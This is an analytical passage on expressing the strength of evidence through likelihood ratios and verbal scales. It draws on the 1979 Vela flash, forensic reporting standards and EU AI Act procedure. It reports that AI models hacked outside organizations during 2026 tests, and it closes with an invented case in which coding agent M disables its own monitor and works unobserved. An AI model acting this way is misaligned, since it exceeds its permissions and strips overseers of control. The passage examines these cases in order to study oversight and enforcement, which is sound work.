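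Wright and De Geer favor another explanation, stray sunlight. The satellite's electronics stopped correcting for background light once a flash triggered them, which usually distorted the recording after about 100 milliseconds. In tests after the event, the distortion sometimes began within 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. The panel had cut off its plots of the 12 earlier explosions where this distortion began, so the plots could not have shown a mismatch caused by it. A memory fault had also destroyed the second half of every recording from July 1972 to March 1978. The satellite had not captured a complete explosion on both sensors for seven years.

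With no mismatches in 12 explosions, the averaging method used earlier for the detector with 300 clean controls gives a 1/14 (7%) probability of a mismatch if the flash was a nuclear test. If a non-nuclear event near the satellite would produce a mismatch 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a test to a non-nuclear event is about 1/13. An analyst who thinks the aging satellite would have produced mismatches for 45% of real explosions gets a ratio of 1/2.

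### "Something else"

The panel suggested instead that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Nobody modeled this in detail. Wright and De Geer argue that debris could have promptly entered the sensors' view from only six of the satellite's 24 solar panels, and that most of it would have flown away from the sensors. In 1980, DIA analysts had gone further, drawing on another laboratory's calculations to put the probability that a single meteoroid caused the signal below one in 100 billion.

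That number cannot be the denominator of a likelihood ratio, because "no test" also includes causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose a single meteoroid makes up 90% of "no test" and an unknown cause makes up the other 10%, and the unknown cause would produce such a flash one time in 100. The probability of the flash without a test is then about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If a test would certainly produce the flash, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 instead of 100 billion, and it depends almost entirely on two guesses about the unknown cause.

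Leaving out the possibility of an unknown cause makes the evidence look too strong, but including it lets a skeptic explain any signal. A skeptic who claims after the event that an unknown cause would have produced exactly this signal is fitting the hypothesis to the data. People who thought the flash was a nuclear test also relied on an unproven assumption, because their explanation required both a bomb and an unusual distortion in the sensor.

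Past unexplained signals allow a rough estimate of how often a non-nuclear event would look like a test, even if no one knows what caused them. The Vela satellites had collected a "zoo" of these signals, and one study examined 83. None had a first pulse like that of a nuclear explosion. If future unexplained events resemble past ones, the 95% upper bound on the chance that one would produce such a pulse is 3.5%, which gives a ratio of at least 28 in favor of a test.

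Wright and De Geer make a similar estimate from brightness and duration. Of the 83 events, 39 were no brighter than the top of a brightness range around the 1979 flash, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. Assuming independence, they multiply the two shares and get 0.017. They then say that such an event would occur once in 5,000 zoo events, or almost 1,400 years of sensor operation. But 0.017 is one in 59, or about 16 years. If secret tests occurred in a sensor's view once in 50 years, the printed figure would favor a test by 28 to 1, while the corrected one would favor a zoo event by about 3 to 1. The nuclear-like first pulse would still count heavily against a zoo event, but brightness and duration alone are much weaker evidence than the paper suggests.

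### Underwater sound

The Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) searched recordings from underwater microphones. Its research director recalls in *The VELA Incident* (Berman, 2019) that every sensor with a clear path picked up a large signal, while the sensors behind undersea ridges picked up none. His team used the arrival times to trace the sound to the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. The signal resembled recordings of US nuclear tests in the Pacific.

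Such a pattern would be quite likely after a test near the islands and very unlikely by coincidence. If the probabilities were 50% and 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 50. But the 300-page report is still secret, and NRL sent it to the White House only after the panel had reported. Garwin says he might well accept that the flash was a nuclear explosion if he could review the report, but not on the basis of a narrative.

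The narrative also contains an error. Berman calls the timing of the flash his "smoking gun". He says it came ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, and a colleague told him that countries conducted such tests at that time. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), a companion paper that Garwin quotes, puts sunrise 2 hours and 24 minutes after the flash. The height of the peak would account for only a few minutes of the difference. The error doesn't discredit the sound recordings, but it is a good reason to want the original report rather than a 40-year-old memory.

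### The ionospheric signal

The Arecibo observatory in Puerto Rico detected a disturbance moving north through the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere. The Defense Intelligence Agency put the chance that such a disturbance would coincide with the flash by accident at no more than 2%. If a small nuclear test would produce a detectable disturbance 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at least 10 in favor of a test. The Naval Research Laboratory dismissed the connection, even though it believed there had been a test.

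Investigators had searched many kinds of records for anything unusual that night. If they checked 20 independent records, each with a 2% chance of showing a coincidence, they had a 33% chance of finding at least one. Garwin also complains that a DIA representative would have counted any random data as support for an explosion, whatever they showed, and evidence treated that way has a likelihood ratio of 1.

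Another apparent match came from a weather satellite crossing Antarctica, which recorded an intense burst of electrons two minutes after the flash. In *Evaluation of Some Geophysical Events on 22 September 1979*, Hones, Baker and Feldman (1981) estimated that the satellite had about a 1% chance of meeting a burst that strong on any one pass. They still judged the burst natural, because other instruments suggested that the activity had begun about three minutes before the flash.

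### Missing fallout and silent sensors

Air Force planes found no radioactive debris. They would almost certainly have found none if there had been no test, but Varona said intelligence specialists accepted that a small explosion near the sea surface might also leave nothing detectable. If searchers would miss the debris of such a test 50% to 80% of the time, finding none has a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 0.8 for a test versus no test.

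Other satellites also recorded nothing, possibly because clouds blocked the flash or because it was outside their view. Berman concedes that a CIA sensor should have detected an explosion but did not, and the Ruina panel relied on this when it rejected NRL's findings.

There may have been some fallout after all. A researcher found iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Its half-life is eight days, so it could not have come from an old test. The NZ Herald reports that the sheep had grazed downwind of the suspected site, where rain fell four days after the flash. Panofsky, a member of the Ruina panel, ridiculed the measurements because he thought the detector had no shielding. De Geer and Wright say he had confused it with another detector in the laboratory. If such iodine would turn up in 20% of cases after a test and in 2% of cases without one, perhaps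 because a hospital or reactor released it, the likelihood ratio is 10.

### Weighing the evidence in words

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, has guidance for weighing evidence that may not come with usable probabilities. Assessors first group similar evidence into lines. They then judge each line's reliability (how likely the information is to be correct) and relevance (how much it would help answer the question if it were correct). Finally, they combine the lines into a conclusion and explain how they reached it.

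The table applies the first two steps to Vela and gives rough likelihood ratios for two imaginary analysts. A ratio above 1 favors a nuclear test.

| Line of evidence | Reliability | Relevance | Skeptic's ratio | Believer's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double flash with matching first pulse | High | High | 28 | 1,000 |
| Mismatch in second pulse | High | Disputed | 1/13 | 1/2 |
| Silence of other sensors | Medium | Medium | 1/3 | 0.8 |
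| Underwater sound | Outsiders cannot judge | High | 1 | 50 |
| Ionospheric disturbance | Medium | Low | 1 | 10 |
| No debris in air samples | High | Low | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Iodine in sheep | Medium | Medium | 1 | 10 |
| Together | | | 0.36 | 1.6 million |

Starting from even odds, the skeptic puts the probability of a test at 26% and the believer is almost certain there was one. The believer's total is surely too high, because the believer gave full weight to matches found in a wide search. But even the first two rows, which concern a single recording, give a combined likelihood ratio of about 2 for the skeptic and 500 for the believer.

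The wording doesn't show how large this disagreement is. Both analysts could accept every entry under reliability and relevance, yet one could write "not proven" and the other "probably a test". EFSA's last step requires them to explain the difference, but it doesn't specify how much weight a matching first pulse should get relative to a mismatched second one.

Likelihood ratios can also hide the reasons behind them. The skeptic gives both the ionospheric disturbance and the underwater sound a ratio of 1, although the first looks like a coincidence and the second may be powerful evidence that the skeptic hasn't seen. Only the verbal judgments make clear that releasing the NRL report could change the result. A number can even appear to settle a question it doesn't address, as DIA's one in 100 billion did. An adjudicator would do better to publish the ratios with verbal judgments that explain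 where each one came from.

### Priors and political stakes

Officials had reasons to suspect particular countries before anyone analyzed the signal. South Africa had apparently prepared a nuclear test site in 1977. Intelligence specialists doubted that it could build so small a bomb by itself, but few American officials knew much about Israel's weapons program. Frank Press asked the Ruina panel to consider only technical questions, not capability or motive. The panel's conclusion was about the signal, but the public could easily take it as the government's answer to whether anyone had tested a bomb.

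Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, explain that confirming an Israeli test could have led to sanctions and undone the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which Carter had brokered six months earlier. They think the flash was a test. Garwin says he saw no pressure and that the panel members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings. Even Berman, who believes the administration buried his report, thought Ruina sincerely believed his own panel's conclusion.

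Whatever the panel's motives, the stakes should have affected the decision to accuse, not the estimated probability of a test. If a false accusation would have been nine times worse than a missed test, the government needed a probability above 90% to make one. It could then have said that a test was 70% likely and that it would accuse no one. The stakes could not justify saying that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", because that is a claim about probability. In private, officials came closer to keeping the two questions separate. Those at a White House meeting in January 1980 agreed that "we don't know what happened, and must proceed in policy terms accordingly". The following month, Carter wrote in his diary of a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had tested a bomb.

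### Arms control and AI

Writers on AI verification now draw on this history. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground tests and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government would tolerate and was not derived from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

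Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare AI training runs above a set amount of computation. Inspectors could check tamper-evident records from data centers, but the access needed to reassure one side may reveal secrets that it could exploit against the other. Restricting access protects those secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Better analysis doesn't remove the conflict, because inspectors can also use it to extract more secrets from the same records. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

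*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. Some treaties relied on intrusive inspections, while the monitoring system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works remotely. AI agreements could similarly combine methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and stresses that governance goals must first be turned into concrete, checkable claims.

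A count of chips may be enough to check a limit on computing power, but it would be almost no help in determining whether a model knowingly deceived its operators. Investigating that charge could require access to activations and training records, which developers and governments have strong reasons to protect. The parties to a rule against such deception would need to decide beforehand who may examine that evidence and how much of their reasoning the examiners must publish. Otherwise, one side could consider the most informative evidence decisive while the other is not allowed to read it, as has happened with the NRL report.

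## The European Commission's planned investigations: reporting the combined result

The argument over the Vela flash has lasted partly because the Navy's report on the underwater sounds is still secret. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has legal powers to obtain unpublished evidence from AI developers. It may soon use these powers on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models hacked outside organizations during tests in 2026. It would then have to explain to the companies, and perhaps to a court, what the combined evidence shows and how strongly.

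### Where the cases stand

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in mid-October that the Commission was looking into both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for advanced models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests concerned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

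On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, then, the Commission had announced no proceedings and made no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic.

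### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, spells out what access may include. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and for the means to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and it can require the provider to turn off logging that would show what the examiners did. This should be enough for examiners to run probes, read activations and rerun edited transcripts without relying on the provider's staff.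 If the provider didn't save the activations from an incident, examiners could recompute them, provided the full transcript and the exact version of the model still exist.

Finding suitable experts may be harder. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It would have to take METR's agreements with Anthropic into account, though they would not automatically rule METR out. Few other groups have comparable experience.

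Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same cap applies to a provider that gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. Before imposing any of these fines, the Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".

The relevant fault is therefore the company's. Whether Mythos 5 represented its target as real is not an element of the offense, although it could bear on how dangerous the model was and what its developer should have expected. A break-in is some evidence of poor precautions, but careful companies have accidents too. If such an incident would occur in a given year at 30% of companies with inadequate containment and 3% of companies with adequate containment, it has a likelihood ratio of 10 for inadequate containment.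 It is much weaker evidence of negligence, which depends on what the company's staff knew and checked.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential material removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file. This access partly solves the problem of evidence that one side cannot read.

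If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it has proved an infringement. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. This separates the precaution from the final finding, which suits a regulator worried about a 20% chance of a grave breach. A case may also end without any finding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likens one of the act's mechanisms to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company promises to change its conduct and the investigation closes.

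### The research exemption

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because the models were being tested. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It also excludes models and systems built and put into service solely for scientific research.

The second exclusion seems unlikely to cover a commercial model. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) reads "sole purpose" narrowly and distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at developing a product. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, under which work counts as scientific partly because it is done at laboratory scale under controlled conditions. Training a small model to study deception would probably qualify, but testing the hacking skills of a model that a company intends to sell probably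 would not. Pistillo concedes that the boundary is unclear.

The exclusion for testing before release is a better defense. Whether it applies depends on when each model first became available, which the Commission can establish. A company that was testing a model already on sale could not use it. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which start a model's lifecycle at its main training run and require providers to assess and reduce serious risks from then on. On this reading, a company that sells a model is also responsible for how it managed risks during development. But the guidelines state that they don't bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also helps the companies because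 it leaves out models that developers use for research before release.

*Article 2* adds that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An exercise that reached real companies over the live internet only by mistake doesn't obviously fit that definition.

Timing could also cause a dispute. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers of the most advanced models had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. The known incidents happened between those dates. The companies may argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before its powers began, and the Commission may reply that any failure to manage the risk continued afterward.

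### How EU courts assess proof

No court has yet reviewed a fine under the AI Act. Competition law is the closest guide, because the Commission also investigates and fines companies there, and they can challenge its decisions before the EU's General Court and then the Court of Justice. In those cases, the Commission bears the burden of proof. Companies facing fines are presumed innocent, so any doubt the judges still have counts in the company's favor.

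Each item of evidence doesn't have to meet that standard alone. In JFE Engineering (2004), a case about a steel-tube cartel, the court required precise and consistent evidence but held that the evidence only had to meet this requirement as a whole. Likelihood ratios show why this makes sense. Suppose the Commission has four independent documents, each with a ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, one document gives a 75% probability of an infringement, and all four together give 99%.

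Viewing evidence as a whole can also hide double counting. If all four documents repeat one employee's account of one meeting, the true joint likelihood ratio may be close to 3. A decision that calls the evidence "consistent" should therefore explain whether the items could have contradicted each other.

The courts also look closely at innocent explanations. In Wood Pulp (1993), the Commission had inferred collusion because producers announced similar prices at similar times. The Court of Justice held that parallel conduct does not prove collusion unless collusion is the only plausible explanation. Court-appointed experts found that the normal workings of the market explained the prices better. In effect, the similar prices had a likelihood ratio near 1, because they were about as likely without collusion as with it.

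The EU courts have not expressed the standard of proof for fines as a number. They came closer for mergers in CK Telecoms (2023), where the Court of Justice held that the Commission must show that a merger is more likely than not to harm competition. But that standard applies to predictions about a market, and the Commission couldn't safely rely on it to punish a company for past conduct.

The Commission could most easily introduce a likelihood ratio into an AI case through an expert's report on a disputed fact. Its preliminary findings would cite the report, the company's experts would challenge particular numbers, and the Commission would explain how the result fitted with the documents and witness evidence. A posterior probability would be harder to defend because it requires a prior. A prior drawn from other companies' incidents is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence,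 and a court may reject a fine that depends on such a prior. If the decision states the break-even prior, the judges can at least see how much the finding depends on the choice of prior.

### Words for the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists have already had to agree on how to report such results. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline on evaluative reporting, which means reporting how far findings support one account over another. Under the guideline, experts should consider at least two competing hypotheses and assess the probability of the findings under each, but leave the probability of the hypotheses to the court. The guideline includes an example of a scale that assigns verbal descriptions to ranges of likelihood ratios.

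| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

For ratios below 1, the expert swaps the hypotheses, so they report a ratio of 1/20 as moderate support for the second hypothesis. The scale works only if the expert estimates the ratio first and then looks up the words. An expert who picks the words without estimating a ratio is giving an impression that nobody can check against test results.

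The hidden-goal probe's flag has a likelihood ratio of 31, which counts as moderate support. The DNA match in the Adams case counts as extremely strong support even at 2 million, the lowest ratio the jury might have used. But at that ratio, Adams was still probably innocent by Donnelly's method. "Extremely strong support" describes the strength of the evidence, and readers who take it to mean "almost certainly guilty" commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

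The scale's boundaries are also arbitrary. Ratios of 90 and 110 get different labels although they are almost the same, while 11 and 90 get the same label. A report that gives both the number and the label avoids most of this problem.

The international standard ISO 21043, completed in 2025, extends the approach to the whole forensic process, from collecting items at a scene to writing the report. Its part on interpretation likewise has experts compare the probability of their observations under competing hypotheses. Neither document was written for language models, but someone examining an AI system could follow both with few changes. The main difficulty would be finding data to support the probabilities.

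### Separating probability from confidence

US intelligence agencies instead report the probability that a judgment is true. Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for analysis, defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Analysts may also state their confidence, which reflects the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgment. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

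A probability and the confidence in it can differ widely. In January 2025, the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair can be highly confident that the probability of heads is 50%. Someone who has read one anonymous report of a break-in may also put the probability that it happened at 50%, but the next document could easily move that figure to 10% or 90%.

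The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes up three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the judgment. An adjudicator deciding whether to wait for more tests mainly needs to know the third. Naming the missing test and estimating how far its result could move the probability is therefore more useful than reporting "low confidence."

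### How readers understand ratios and labels

Experiments suggest that readers often misjudge even carefully worded evidence. In 2013, Kristy Martire and colleagues gave 494 students and online workers a summary of a theft trial that included an expert's testimony against the accused. The researchers varied the strength of the testimony (low, moderate or high) and whether the expert used words or a number. Participants said how strongly they believed the accused was guilty before and after reading the testimony. Their beliefs changed in roughly similar ways for words and numbers, but much less than Bayes' rule required.

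When the expert gave only weak support for guilt, many participants became less inclined to believe the accused was guilty, as if the evidence pointed to innocence. This "weak evidence effect" was clearest when the expert expressed that support in words. In a second experiment with 411 people, some participants received evidence favoring the accused, and weak evidence of that kind did not backfire in the same way.

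A likely explanation is that people expect a prosecution expert to report strong evidence, so "weak support" sounds like an admission that the prosecution has no case. That inference is sometimes reasonable, since a prosecutor with better evidence would normally present it, but the participants were supposed to judge the evidence in front of them.

In 2014, Martire and colleagues compared four formats for presenting expert evidence. They gave 404 people a short account of a burglary trial in which the expert used a number, a verbal label, a table showing the label's place on the scale, or a visual scale. Of the four formats, the number produced changes in belief closest to what the expert intended and was the most resistant to the weak evidence effect.

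Numbers don't always help people judge the strength of evidence. In 2015, William Thompson and Eryn Newman had 541 online workers read about a case with either a DNA match or a shoe mark. The expert described the strength of the evidence with a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. Verdicts tracked the strength of the DNA evidence in all three formats, but they tracked the strength of the shoe mark only when the expert gave a random match probability. Many participants also made the mistakes behind the prosecutor's and defense lawyer's fallacies. People apparently already have views on how reliable DNA and shoe marks are, but few will have settled views on activation probes.

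Giving numbers alongside words seems to help readers interpret statements of probability. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret statements from the UN's climate panel. Readers took the panel's verbal terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

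All these participants read short texts and did not deliberate for as long as a regulator would. Officials and judges may do better, but nobody should assume so without testing them. The weak evidence effect is a particular risk in AI cases because many internal readings are weak. Anthropic's statement that its tools "weakly suggested" a conflict inside Mythos 5 may have left some readers more convinced that the model was sincere. A report should say which hypothesis an item favors before saying how strongly, and give a number wherever it can.

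### A model report

The incident and all the figures in the following one-page report are invented. A rule forbids a model from knowingly disabling its own monitoring. Model M, a coding agent, stopped the program monitoring it and then worked unobserved for 40 minutes.

Question: Did M recognize the program as its monitor when it stopped it?

The examiners considered two hypotheses about why M stopped the program. Either M recognized it as its monitor, or M took it for a leftover job and stopped it to free memory. They also considered whether an employee had told M to stop the program, but excluded this because the complete instruction log contains no such order.

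| Evidence | Produced by | Group | Probability if M recognized it | Probability if M did not | Ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M left three larger jobs running | Cloud host | Actions | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 (4–10) |
| 2. M's reasoning called the program a leftover job | Developer | M's words | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1/2 (1/3–1) |
| 3. M later denied recognizing it | Developer | M's words | – | – | Not counted |
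| 4. A probe for recognition of monitoring flagged the transcript | Independent expert | Internal readings | 0.80 | 0.04 | 20 (10–30) |
| 5. An autoencoder's description mentioned oversight | Developer | Internal readings | – | – | Not counted |
| 6. M left the program running in 45 of 50 reruns that labeled it clearly | Independent expert | Reruns | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1/2 (1/3–2/3) |
| Together | | | | | 30 (4–200) |

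To limit dependence between items, the examiners counted one item from each group and chose it before seeing any results. Item 3 comes from the same source as item 2. Item 5 uses the same activations as item 4 and has no measured false-alarm rate. All the groups except the first depend on M's own behavior under questioning or testing, so some dependence may remain, and 30 may be too high.

In tests, the probe flagged 40 of 50 transcripts in which M had been trained to recognize a monitor, and 16 of 400 in which M stopped ordinary jobs. The other probabilities are the examiners' judgments.

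The evidence is about 30 times more probable if M recognized its monitor than under the alternative hypothesis, which is moderate support for recognition on the ENFSI scale.

| Probability before this evidence | After, with a ratio of 4 | After, with a ratio of 30 | After, with a ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 23% | 67% |
| 10% | 31% | 77% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 97% | 99.5% |

The combined ratio would be 1.5 without the probe, and 8 if the probe's false-alarm rate on transcripts like this one were 15% instead of 4%. An earlier run in which M called the program a monitor would raise the ratio. So far only the developer has confirmed that the transcript comes from this version of M, so a second team should check the original records.

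### Reading the report

The range from 4 to 200 comes from setting all four ratios to their lowest values and then to their highest. The ratios are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. The range shows readers that the support could be anything from weak to moderately strong, although some statisticians would object to giving a range at all, as the dispute after R v T showed.

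The list of producers also shows that the developer supplied the only counted item based on M's words, and that item favors the developer. If the developer's log of analyses is incomplete, the adjudicator could set that item's ratio to 1, which would double the total to 60. The probe matters far more, and the independent expert both ran and tested it. A developer contesting the result should therefore concentrate on the 400 control transcripts, for example by arguing that they contain too few cases in which M stopped a program with an unfamiliar name.

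An adjudicator who started at 10% could write that M "likely" recognized its monitor, but should add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the result depends mainly on one probe. If the standard of proof is 0.95, a likelihood ratio of 30 supports a finding only if the adjudicator started at 39% or higher.

### What the expert and the adjudicator decide

The expert is responsible for the probabilities in the evidence table, the tests behind them, the groups, the combined ratio and the account of what would change it. The expert can also calculate the table of posteriors, which is only arithmetic, but shouldn't recommend a row. The adjudicator is responsible for the prior and the standard of proof. The Adams jurors received a form for choosing their own probabilities, and a regulator with months to decide can reasonably be expected to choose and explain its own.

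The adjudicator and the expert have to settle the hypotheses together. The adjudicator decides what the rule forbids and turns it into a factual question. The developer should be able to propose innocent explanations, and the expert should say whether the available evidence can distinguish them. If the adjudicator later changes the question, for example from whether M recognized its monitor as a monitor to whether M suspected that it might be one, the expert has to estimate the ratios again.

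The likelihood ratio should not include doubts about the law. If the Commission thinks there is a 60% chance that a court will agree with its interpretation of the research exemption, multiplying that by the probability that M recognized its monitor would produce a number that is useful for neither the legal question nor the factual one. The Commission has to take a position on the law and give its reasons, and the courts can correct it.

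The Commission would both investigate the case and decide it in the first instance, so its officials might be tempted to adjust the ratio once they knew the prior. The Commission could reduce that risk by having an independent expert sign the evidence table before the officials who draft the decision choose a prior. If the company then sued, the Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The judges could replace a disputed ratio and check whether the finding of fact still held, but they would also need separate evidence that the company itself had been at least negligent.
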